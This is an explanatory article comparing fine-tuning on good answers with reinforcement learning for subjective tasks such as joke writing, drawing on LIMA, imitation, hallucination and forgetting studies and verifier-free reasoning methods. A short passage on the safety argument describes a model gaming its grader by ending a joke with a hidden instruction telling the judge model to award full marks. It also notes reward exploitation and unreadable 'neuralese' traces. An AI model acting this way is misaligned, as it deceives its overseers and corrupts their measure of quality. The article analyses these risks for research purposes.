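# Can fine-tuning on good answers replace reinforcement learning on subjective tasks?

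## The question and the two training methods

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are the two main methods for adapting a language model to a particular kind of work after it has learned to predict general text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give a higher probability to answers that somebody already considers good. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers commonly use both. RL has worked very well on tasks where a computer can test for success, such as writing a program that runs correctly. It is much less clear whether RL is also needed for tasks that have no such test.

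Suppose a developer wants a model to respond well to the request "write a short joke about airports". The developer could pay comedians for a few thousand jokes and train the model to imitate them, or let the model write jokes, have something rate them, and train on the ratings. Imitation requires people who can write good jokes, whereas rating requires a judge whose taste stays reliable over far more jokes than any person would want to read.

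### Subjective and exactly graded tasks

Writing the airport joke is a subjective task because people can judge one answer better than another, but no exact procedure can check the answers. Writing a story, giving advice and planning research are also subjective tasks, which some authors call "fuzzy" or "inexactly graded". In an exactly graded task, a program can check the answers reliably. The usual example is code with unit tests, which are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right result. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are another example, because software verifies every step. Only the check has to be exact. Unit tests can determine whether a program works even if the customer described it in vague English.

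Most real tasks are a mixture of the two kinds. Code can pass its tests and still be unreadable, or even wrong if the tests miss the error. A program that compares a mathematical answer with the official solution can reject a correct answer written in an equivalent form. Subjective tasks also have parts that can be checked exactly. A program can count the words in a joke, and a research plan may include a sample-size calculation that is either right or wrong. It is therefore useful to know how much of an answer's quality an exact check would capture, which for the joke is close to none.

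### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT starts from a set of prompts, each paired with a known-good answer, meaning an answer that people have written or selected as good and that serves as a training target. Whoever produced the answers is the demonstrator. Here the demonstrators are comedians, though a stronger language model can also play the part. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, write the objective as making the average of −log p(y | x) as small as possible, where x is the prompt, y the known-good answer and p the probability that the model gives to y. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so for an answer of n tokens the loss is a sum:

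loss = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]

Suppose the known-good answer is only two tokens long. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and then, with that token in place, gives the second a probability of 0.1. With natural logarithms the loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. Most of it comes from the token that the model found unlikely, and training pushes hardest there. If the second probability rises to 0.4, the loss falls to about 1.6. (Many implementations divide by the number of tokens, which changes the scale and little else.)

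Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, uses the same loss as SFT. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason End to End*, a blog post that works through the formulas, points out that the model generates nothing during pretraining. It sees only true sequences and learns to predict their next tokens. The same is true of SFT, which makes it stable and keeps its compute needs low. But the model is trained to continue the demonstrator's words, and in use it has to continue its own. If its set-up for the joke differs a little from anything a comedian would have written, it has to write a punchline for a set-up that the training data never covered. Jiang and colleagues trace this weakness to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a machine copies an expert's actions and small errors compound in the same way.

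### Reinforcement learning

In RL the model receives only the prompt and writes answers itself. Each answer, together with any reasoning before it, is called a rollout. A grader then scores each rollout. The grader can be a person, but RL produces too many rollouts for people to read, so on subjective tasks the grader is usually a model. A reward model is trained on human ratings or comparisons to predict how people would score an answer. A judge model is a general language model prompted to score answers, often with a rubric, a written list of criteria ("the punchline is surprising", "the joke is about airports").

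The training objective has two parts:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The reward r(x, y) is the grader's score for answer y to prompt x, and the average is over answers that the current model, π, generates. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far π has drifted from the starting model, π₀. It is the average, over the current model's own answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become since the start. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. With β at 0.5, a joke that has become four times as likely loses about 0.7 points (0.5 × log 4), so a score of 8 counts as 7.3. Jiang and colleagues explain the penalty mainly as a way to keep training stable. On subjective tasks it also guards against over-optimisation, in which further training keeps raising the grader's score while true quality falls.

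Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training a model on scores, compares rollouts for the same prompt with each other. Say the model writes four airport jokes and the grader gives them 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of ten. Each joke's advantage is its score minus the mean of 5, so the advantages are −3, −1, +1 and +3. Leaving aside the drift penalty, training then makes every token of the joke that scored 8 more likely, does the same with a third of the weight for the joke that scored 6, and makes the other two jokes less likely. GRPO in its usual form also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, which turns them into about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3.

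Only the differences within the group count. A more generous grader that gave 4, 6, 8 and 10 would have produced the same advantages. If all four jokes get a 5, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If all four jokes are dreadful but their scores differ, training still raises the probability of the highest-scoring one. Unlike SFT, the method therefore depends on the model sometimes writing something better than its average and on the grader giving it a higher score.

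### Whose answers, and whether the model sees bad ones

The methods differ in whose answers the model learns from. In SFT, the answers come from the demonstrator and stay fixed as the model changes. In RL, they come from the current model, so researchers call this training on-policy. An on-policy learner gets feedback on its current mistakes, including ones that a set of good jokes wouldn't address because no comedian would make them. However, it gets no feedback on jokes it never writes.

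The two methods also differ in whether the model learns from bad answers. SFT trains it only on good ones. In RL, about half of the rollouts in a typical group have a negative advantage, and the model learns to avoid them. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, similarly says that SFT adjusts the model token by token towards a specific response, whereas training on human preferences works on whole responses and teaches the model which response is better and which kinds to avoid.

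SFT does lower the probability of some answers. The probabilities for the next token add up to one, so raising the comedian's word from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the combined probability of all other words by 0.3. But the loss doesn't measure how good those other words are, so SFT can't distinguish a word that would have made an equally good joke from one that would have ruined it.

Jiang and colleagues make the same point with algebra in their survey. SFT has exactly the same gradient (the direction in which training moves the model) as a strange kind of RL, in which the model samples its own answers and gets a reward only when a sample matches the known-good answer word for word. That reward is one divided by the probability of the answer. If the model would write the comedian's joke one time in twenty, it gets a reward of 20 when it writes that joke and zero when it writes any other, even one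 that is just as funny.

Jiang and colleagues take the identity to mean that SFT is a special case of RL and that techniques for one may help the other. That seems fair mathematically, but the two are not interchangeable in practice. SFT does not require waiting for the model to produce the comedian's exact words by chance, or building a grader that would recognise other good jokes.

### Reasoning traces, and current practice

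Most strong models now produce a reasoning trace, which is the text, or the internal vectors, that comes before the final answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a blog post for general readers, says traces help because a language model passes each input through a fixed stack of processing layers, perhaps a hundred in the largest models, and a hard problem may need more steps than that. If the model writes an intermediate result as text, it can read the result back in and run through the stack again. For a joke, the trace might list ten things that annoy people about airports and try a punchline on each.

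Text carries less information than a model's internal vectors, which are lists of thousands of numbers. A model could instead reason by feeding these vectors straight back into itself without turning them into words. The resulting trace is nicknamed "neuralese", and people cannot read it. No leading model is known to reason this way from start to finish. OpenAI's Astra loops some of its layers, but it still writes a text trace, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says its depth of computation stays within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Astral Codex Ten, endless looping is not yet trainable, partly because models learned to reason from text that people wrote.

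People very rarely publish the thinking behind their jokes, so a collection of known-good answers normally has no reasoning traces for a model to imitate. RL avoids this problem because the model generates its own traces, and a good score makes the whole rollout more likely, including the trace.

The RLHF Book describes the current training sequence. After pretraining, developers use SFT, mainly to teach the model the question-and-answer format. They then tune the model to human preferences, often by RL against a reward model, and then add RL on tasks that can be graded exactly. RL uses a small but growing share of training compute. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on RL for its R1 model, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and the book predicts that compute use after pretraining will keep rising.

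### The claim that good answers are enough

An essay posted on the online forum LessWrong in June 2026 argues against this practice on subjective tasks. To train a reward model, people have to label many good and bad answers, and each label is a single number, which carries very little information. The model being trained may then find ways to score higher than its answers deserve, some of them too subtle for researchers to notice. SFT needs no reward model, only a set of answers known to be good. To train reasoning as well, the essay proposes using neuralese traces, through which the ordinary SFT loss can train the model directly.

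The essay concedes that replacing RL with fine-tuning on good answers largely gives up the prospect of training a model far beyond human level, which attracts many laboratories to RL. It argues that this loss matters less on subjective tasks, except for agents (models that use tools and act over many steps), which it says will probably need RL whatever the task.

Three separate claims are bundled together here, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

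The essay gives reasons to hope that imitation works as well as RL, but it reports no experiment. The prevailing view is that it doesn't. The RLHF Book says that many papers after ChatGPT's release offered limited fine-tuning as an approximate substitute for RL from human feedback, and concludes that the field has repeatedly found RL and its relatives hard to do without, even though they need more data, computing and time. Much depends on the generation-verification gap, the extent to which judging an answer is easier to learn than producing one. Many people who could never write a good joke can recognise one. If models are like them, training with a grader can teach a model things about what is funny that it would struggle to learn from examples alone. If judging jokes is about as hard to learn as writing them, a grader will add much less.

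A model that perfectly imitated its comedians would be only as funny as they are. That ceiling is a serious limit on exactly graded tasks, where a program can check a solution that no person could have found. The essay's view that it matters less for subjective tasks is more an impression than an argument, though the essay adds that RL is not the only way to exceed human ability. The view makes some sense for jokes, because human taste defines success and a developer may be delighted with a model that matches a good professional every time. The ceiling is more worrying for research planning, where a plan better than any expert's would be very valuable and people might recognise its merit only years later.

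The essay argues that imitation is safer than RL because a comedian who writes a joke for the training set never looks at the model's output, so the model gets no practice in fooling anyone. Under RL it does get practice, and a joke that ends with a hidden instruction to the judge model to award full marks would earn a high score. This argument covers only one route to bad behaviour. A model that doesn't trick graders can still be unsafe for other reasons, and the essay's version of imitation replaces a trace that people can read with one that they cannot. The safety argument also depends on quality, because a developer whose imitation-trained model tells noticeably worse jokes will probably go back to using a grader.

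## Collecting good answers and imitating them

If imitation is to replace a grader, the known-good answers must contain everything the model needs to learn, so most of the work goes into collecting them. The training run can be tiny. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, and used no RL. Though old, it remains the best-known test of how well a model can learn from a small, careful collection, and it describes most of the choices a developer faces.

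### Writing, selecting and checking the answers

A developer can pay people to write answers or can select existing ones. Zhou and colleagues selected 400 answers from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, 200 articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum where people write fiction from a given premise. They wrote another 200 answers themselves and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

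"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" relied largely on votes to select answers from Stack Exchange. It kept the top answer to a question if it had a score of at least 10, then dropped answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. The most popular replies on Reddit are often sarcastic, so the stories from there were picked by hand. Votes are only useful if the voters wanted what the developer wants, so they would probably work for choosing jokes about airports but work badly for choosing medical advice.

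On a subjective task, the developer also needs to know whether curators agree on what makes an answer good. The usual check is to have two curators independently rate some of the same answers and see how often they agree. Zhou and colleagues report agreement among the people who judged the finished model, not among curators, but the same measure would work for curators. Each judge picks the better of two answers or calls a tie. A pair of judges gets one point if their labels match, half a point if only one called a tie, and zero otherwise.

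Over 50 comparisons, crowd workers scored 82 per cent for agreement with each other, and the researchers scored 78 per cent among themselves. Two people choosing among the three labels at random would score 56 per cent, so agreement was decent, but the raters still disagreed often. Curators who score close to 56 per cent have no shared standard, and the developer should decide whose taste counts before collecting more answers.

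### How many answers, and what to hold out

More answers of the same kind helped surprisingly little. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, and had ChatGPT rate its helpfulness on a six-point scale. Making the filtered Stack Exchange set up to sixteen times larger did not improve the rating. With 2,000 training answers, removing the quality and style filters lowered it by half a point. Training on wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question, gave worse results than training on the more varied Stack Exchange, although the two sites differ in other ways too.

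Adding 30 example dialogues, a kind missing from the original 1,000 answers, raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45 to 76 per cent. A thousand answers therefore looks like a sensible first target, after which the developer should look for kinds of prompt that the set lacks. However, the plateau depends on ChatGPT's ratings. If the 2023 version couldn't tell good answers from very good ones, quality could have kept rising while the score stayed flat.

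Zhou and colleagues held out 300 prompts for the final test and 50 more for deciding when to stop training. They chose the stopping point by reading the model's answers to those 50 prompts, because held-out loss was a poor guide to quality. As training went on, the model's loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse, which is normally a sign that a model is memorising its training set, yet the answers it generated got better. This makes sense for a subjective task, where a prompt has many good answers and held-out loss measures the probability of only one.

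They also had different people write the training and test prompts, though they admit the two groups had been in close contact. For the airport jokes, holding out whole topics and at least one comedian would be wise.

### What LIMA showed

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on the 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL from human feedback, 65 per cent of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 lower-quality examples. The researchers separately checked 50 of LIMA's answers and rated half as excellent and six as failures.

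Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Their results fit that view, but they are weak evidence that SFT can replace RL. DaVinci003 started from a different pretrained model, so its loss to LIMA may have nothing to do with how OpenAI trained it afterwards. Applying RL to LIMA's own base model would have been a more direct test. The headline figure also counts ties in LIMA's favour, and the workers still preferred GPT-4's answer outright 57 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA was less robust than commercial models and that writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort.

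Newer work has mostly gone in other directions. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues list methods such as choosing training examples by how much information they add and having models generate and refine the answers. They also find that application studies increasingly take their data from open-weight models. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat LIMA's test on stories or advice with a current base model. A stronger base model would presumably need fewer examples to learn a format, but whether it would need fewer to learn good taste is an open question.

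### Weak demonstrators count too

SFT teaches a model to reproduce the whole mix of its demonstrators. Suppose a good comedian wrote 70 per cent of the jokes and a weak one wrote the rest, and the prompts don't reveal who wrote which. If the model writes like the good comedian with probability q, the part of the loss that depends on q is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, so a model that wrote like the good comedian 90 per cent of the time would have a higher loss than one that matched the training set, and training would move q back towards 0.7.

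The mix can also vary by prompt. If the weak comedian wrote all the jokes about lost luggage, the model will learn to write weak jokes about lost luggage. Dropping the weak comedian solves this if the curators can identify them, which is another reason to measure how much the curators agree.

### Style without substance

Even when every training answer is good, fine-tuning can make a model less accurate while people still rate its answers highly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the fine-tuning lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20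 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, the base model produced a list in 13 per cent of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training, it did so in 81 per cent, close to the 83 per cent for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. In one example, the trained model explained the difference between two algorithms in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

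This probably happens because almost every training answer shows the same habits of style, so the model sees them thousands of times, whereas a given fact may appear only once. Gudibande and colleagues put more weight on the gap in knowledge between the two models, which a modest amount of fine-tuning could not close. Two of their results support this explanation. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data, and imitation worked when it was narrow, with about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to Wikipedia-style questions raising the same 13-billion-parameter model from 20 to 27. A developer with a strong base model and one well-defined task should therefore have less trouble with this failure.

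Casual raters won't notice when a model has learned style without content, and GPT-4 as a rater showed the same trend as the crowd workers. This is a problem for LIMA, whose main evidence is crowd preference. A better check is to measure style and content separately as the training set grows. For research plans, the content measure could be the number of serious flaws a specialist finds. If the plans look more professional but the number of flaws stays the same, the model is learning style. Style and content are harder to separate in jokes because delivery is part of what makes a joke good, but a model can still learn the rhythm of a punchline without learning to be funny.

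### Unfamiliar facts teach invention

A known-good answer often contains facts that the demonstrator knows but the model hasn't learned. The model can lower its loss on such an answer only by memorising those facts, which also trains it to state things its existing knowledge doesn't support. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained this way also make unsupported statements when answering other questions.

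They first tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could already recall. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples and collected the model's top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training set.

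The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it did so it got worse at other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share learned) − 8.3 × (unknown share learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. In a set of half known and half unknown facts, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. With such a set, accuracy actually fell from 43.0 to 38.8 between the best stopping point and the end of training. The damage was far worse when every training fact was unknown, with accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly falling from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent over the same stretch of training.

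*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests how the habit spreads. It finds that models that have learned new facts become more likely to produce the names in those facts, even in unrelated contexts. When they can't answer a question, they tend to give the kind of response that was paired with unfamiliar questions in training.

Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, and so did removing the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 59 per cent of the test questions and got 62 per cent of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43 to 36 per cent and wrong answers fell from 57 to 22 per cent. For advice, the large drop in wrong answers is usually worth the smaller drop in correct ones.

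However, training on facts that the model sometimes got right gave better results overall than training only on facts it always got right (43.6 against 40.5 per cent), because the model learned to retrieve facts it had recalled unreliably.

These findings come from one model and short factual questions, and Gekhman and colleagues say that filtering still needs testing on long answers. The risk matters much more for research plans full of citations and sample sizes than for fiction, which is meant to be invented. A developer can check for this by setting aside a few hundred questions that the base model answers reliably and asking them again after every pass through the data. If accuracy drops, the training answers are probably teaching the model to make things up.

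### Errors compound over long answers

SFT gives the model no practice in recovering from its own slips. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. If an imitator errs with probability ε per step when it follows the demonstrator's path, and the task has T steps, then

extra cost ≤ ε × T²

where each step can cost at most one point. One factor of T is there because a longer task gives more chances to slip, and the other because an early slip can spoil everything after it.

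Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance, at each token, of making a mistake that spoils that token and every later one. The bound allows an average of 1 spoiled token in a 100-token joke and 100 in a 1,000-token story. A direct calculation gives about half as many, 0.5 and 48, and they increase almost as fast with length. If each mistake spoiled only its own token, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

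The bound describes the worst case, and there are good reasons to expect a language model to do better. If the model can recover from a clumsy sentence, the loss in quality grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length. The bound also treats the error rate per token as fixed, but longer demonstrations give the model more tokens to learn from, so the error rate can fall if the same skills apply throughout an answer. Later theory makes this precise by showing that, in favourable conditions where each answer gets a single overall mark, the number of demonstrations a model needs doesn't have to grow with length.

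There is little direct evidence on long subjective answers. LIMA's first version, trained only on single replies, stopped following the prompt within three exchanges in 6 out of 10 conversations. Compounding error could explain this, but Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the unfamiliar format. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training data reduced these failures, which supports their explanation.

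To test whether errors compound, researchers can have the model finish some stories from a first half written by a person and others from a first half it wrote itself, then have people rate only the endings. Errors are probably building up if the endings are clearly worse after the model's own openings, but if they are equally poor, the model is just bad at endings. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over repeated rounds of interaction, so that the learner encounters situations created by its own mistakes. Collecting corrections on the model's own drafts would apply this remedy to stories, although it is less convenient than using a fixed training set.

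### Older skills fade

Fine-tuning on one task can damage a model's performance on others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT and RL on a simulated robot task and, using a 3-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested each on its new task and on unrelated benchmarks. Among models equally good at the new task, those trained with SFT had consistently lost more of their old skills than those trained with RL, which had lost almost none even without a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

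Their explanation depends on which good answers the model ends up giving. Suppose a model writes a good joke about queues 40 per cent of the time, a good joke about luggage 10 per cent of the time, and a bad joke otherwise. RL with a grader that only marks jokes as good or bad tends to scale up both kinds of good joke in proportion, to 80 and 20 per cent. SFT on a comedian who writes only about luggage moves the model to 100 per cent luggage. Both models now always write good jokes, but the KL divergence from the original model is log 2 (about 0.7) after RL and log 10 (about 2.3) after SFT.

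That distance predicted forgetting better than anything else Shenfeld and colleagues tried, including how much the model's weights had changed. (Their best predictor was a version of the KL divergence that averages over the starting model's answers instead of the trained model's.) It accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71 per cent in the language models.

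In the toy task, the researchers could also calculate which set of correct answers lay closest to the starting model. SFT on that set caused *less* forgetting than RL. So SFT usually causes more forgetting because of the answers it trains on, which demonstrators choose without regard to what the model would have written. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also traces RL's advantage to its use of the model's own answers, and finds that SFT causes much less forgetting when it trains on answers the model has recently generated.

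Every task in Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison had a right answer or a clear test of success, and they say it is unknown whether the pattern holds for the largest models or for more varied kinds of writing. It might be stronger on subjective tasks, because answers can be good in more ways, so a demonstrator's answers can be further from the model's. A developer can rerun general benchmarks after training, and can measure the drift on the new prompts during training without old data. The toy result also suggests an easy precaution for when curators rate two answers equally, which is to keep the one to which the starting model assigns a higher probability.

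### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, tried to repair the loss itself. Seen as a kind of RL, SFT divides its reward by the answer's probability, and Wu and colleagues blame this for its tendency to memorise. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token:

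loss = −[ p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ ]

Here pₜ is the probability of the demonstrator's t-th token, and training treats the multiplier in front of each logarithm as a constant. This is a one-line change in code.

A model computes a raw score for each possible token, then turns the scores into probabilities. SFT raises the raw score of the demonstrator's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Dynamic Fine-Tuning raises it in proportion to p(1 − p). For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, these factors are 0.5 and 0.9 under SFT, and 0.25 and 0.09 under Dynamic Fine-Tuning. SFT therefore raises the score of the less likely token more, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning changes that score only slightly.

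Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and measured average accuracy, in per cent, over five benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | SFT | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

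Dynamic Fine-Tuning also helped with code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with unit tests, it raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's score from 62.2 to 67.7 per cent, while SFT lowered it to 54.9. The gap between the two methods narrowed when Wu and colleagues used better demonstrations, which were filtered solutions from a stronger reasoning model. With these, the smaller Qwen model reached 29.2 per cent after SFT and 38.2 after Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

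These tasks are all graded exactly, and I doubt that the gains would carry over to jokes. Wu and colleagues suggest that the method works partly by ignoring noise, since a token that the model finds very unlikely may be a demonstrator's mistake or an arbitrary choice of wording. That is often true in a worked solution, but the least predictable word in a joke may well be the punchline, so a method that plays down surprising words could teach the model to write competent set-ups with weak punchlines. The same weighting might also lead the model to make up fewer facts, because it trains only weakly on facts that are new to the model, but Wu and colleagues didn't test that. They say that ordinary SFT may remain the better choice for teaching new facts.

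## Learning to reason when only the final answer is given

Jokes and proofs usually come without the thinking behind them, so SFT on them trains a model to go straight from the prompt to the answer. The model can lose reasoning ability it already had. In *NOVER* (2025), a paper on training without a grader, a 7-billion-parameter model got 58 per cent of a set of general reasoning questions right when prompted to think first, but only 45 per cent after SFT on 2,000 answers without reasoning.

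Since early 2025, several research groups have tried much the same solution. The model writes its own reasoning trace, and the training program measures how probable the trace makes a known good answer, such as a comedian's joke. A trace that makes the answer more probable was presumably a useful line of thought, so training makes similar traces more likely. This method uses RL techniques, including rollouts, advantages and often a drift penalty, but it trains on the same data as SFT and doesn't need a person or model to judge whether an answer is good.

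### Treating the trace as hidden

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, derive the method from the ordinary SFT objective. They treat the trace as a hidden variable, something that influences the answer but is missing from the data. For a prompt x, the model writes a trace c and then an answer, so the probability that it gives the known-good answer y is an average over all the traces it might write:

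p(y | x) = average over c of p(y | x, c)

Ideally, training would raise the logarithm of this average. The trouble is that a few sampled traces give a biased estimate of that logarithm's gradient. Tang and colleagues get round this with Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

log p(y | x) ≥ average over c of log p(y | x, c)

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the quantity to be maximized, and a few traces are enough for an unbiased estimate of the bound's gradient. The method, JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization), raises the bound in the expectation that the quantity itself will also rise.

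Suppose the model has only two traces for the airport prompt and writes each half the time. One is a ramble about planes, and after it the comedian's joke has a probability of 0.02. The other is about how people queue at the gate long before boarding starts, and after it the joke has a probability of 0.20. (A whole joke would have a far smaller probability, but the arithmetic works the same way.) The joke's true log probability is log 0.11, or −2.21. The bound is the average of log 0.02 and log 0.20, which is −2.76. The two would be equal only if every trace made the joke equally likely.

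The gradient of the bound has a part that changes the trace and a part that changes the answer:

[log p(y | x, c) − baseline] × (direction that makes c more likely) + (direction that makes y more likely after c)

The trace part is ordinary RL, with the log-probability of the known-good answer as the reward. Each trace's baseline is the average reward of the other traces for the same prompt. The rambling trace therefore has an advantage of −3.91 − (−1.61), or about −2.3, and the trace about queues has +2.3. (In practice JEPO rescales the advantages and clips them to between −1 and 1.) The answer part is plain SFT on the comedian's joke, except that the model's own trace comes before it. If the model wrote no trace, only this part would remain and JEPO would be the same as SFT.

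The best weight for the answer part depends on the length of the answers. For short mathematical answers, Tang and colleagues found that a weight between 0 and 0.01 worked best. They suspect that a heavier weight leads the model to memorise the answer regardless of the trace. For proofs, a weight of about 1 was important, and without the answer part the model's loss on new proofs levelled off at a higher value. They attribute this to the trace usually being an outline of the proof, which the model still has to learn to write out. Stories and research plans are probably more like proofs in this respect.

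They also tighten the bound by averaging the probabilities of several traces before taking the logarithm. With two sampled traces per update, the bound in the example averages −2.48, about halfway from the simple version's bound to the true value. Averaging first also improves the SFT part. When the two traces are one of each kind, ten elevenths of the weight goes to writing the joke after the trace about queues, whereas the simple version splits the weight equally. In tests on mathematics, this version did better than the simple one, and using more traces per update helped further.

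### Other ways to score a trace

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhou and Liu of LIMA) introduces VeriFree, which leaves out the logarithm and rewards a trace with p(y | x, c). The two airport traces therefore get 0.02 and 0.20. The same number multiplies the SFT part. If there is only one correct answer, the average gradient is the same as in RL with a grader that gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, but it is less noisy because the model doesn't have to sample the correct answer.

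Zhou and colleagues argue that the multiplier keeps the model from learning to ignore its own reasoning. For example, a trace about apples might end with "a total of 7" when the right answer is 6. JEPO's simple version still trains the model at full strength to write "6" after that trace. VeriFree barely trains on the example, because "6" is improbable after such a trace.

However, the probability of a whole answer shrinks quickly with length. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the reward and the SFT part are both close to zero. The logarithm of that probability is about −69, which is manageable. VeriFree's training answers all had fewer than seven tokens, which is too short for most jokes.

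*NOVER* uses perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. The method adjusts the perplexity for the length of the trace and then ranks the traces for each prompt. On open-ended tasks with eight traces, the best gets a reward of 1, the next 7/8, and so on down to 1/8. On tasks with one right answer, only the best trace gets a reward. Ranking discards the size of the differences between scores, which varied so much between prompts that it made training unstable. Scoring takes about 5 per cent of training time, and generating rollouts takes most of the rest.

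Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, treat all such rewards as different ways to combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Their own method, Native Reasoning Training, comes in several versions. The one with the best results on two of their three models gives each token a weight of −log p₀, where p₀ is the token's probability with no trace at all:

reward = −(p₁ log p₀₁ + p₂ log p₀₂ + … + pₙ log p₀ₙ)

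Here pₜ is the probability of the t-th token after the trace, and p₀ₜ is its probability without a trace. A trace that does no better than an empty one scores zero.

Suppose that, without a reasoning trace, a model gives nine tokens of a ten-token joke a probability of 0.95 each and the surprising one 0.05. A thoughtful trace raises the surprising token's probability to 0.15 and changes nothing else, while an empty remark raises each of the nine easy tokens to 0.97. If the reward is the plain average of the ten probabilities, the empty remark gains more than the thoughtful trace, 0.018 against 0.010. Under Wang and colleagues' weights, the thoughtful trace gains 0.30 and the remark 0.01. Their weighting should suit jokes better than Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which gives surprising tokens less weight.

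### How the reasoning breaks down

These rewards come from the model's own probabilities, and training can exploit their flaws. In early versions of *NOVER*, some models produced ever longer and more garbled traces, while others almost stopped reasoning and wrote little more than the name of the academic subject. The researchers think this happened because the copy of the model that computes the perplexities became too different from the model in training. They now update the copy every 100 steps and add a reward for traces that are both shorter and more useful than others in the group. With these changes, training stayed stable for more than 200,000 steps.

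Wang and colleagues saw a similar collapse in RLPR, an earlier method that rewards the plain average of the token probabilities. Its traces quickly became short and repetitive, as expected from the ten-token example. Traces from Native Reasoning Training stayed long and varied, and a judge model rated their quality as steady or improving.

The collapses show that a method without a grader can still be exploited. The comedian has already written the joke, so the model can't tailor it to please a grader, but it can learn reasoning traces that raise the joke's probability for reasons unrelated to good thinking.

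### Results against SFT

Wang and colleagues ran the most useful comparison, because they trained the same three models on the same 200,000 general questions and answers with each method. The figures are average scores, in per cent, over nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction-following:

| Method | Reward for a trace | Llama, 3B | Mistral, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
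| SFT | no trace | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| JEPO | log-probability of the answer | 34.1 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| VeriFree | probability of the answer | 35.2 | 45.1 | 48.1 |
| RLPR | average token probability | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
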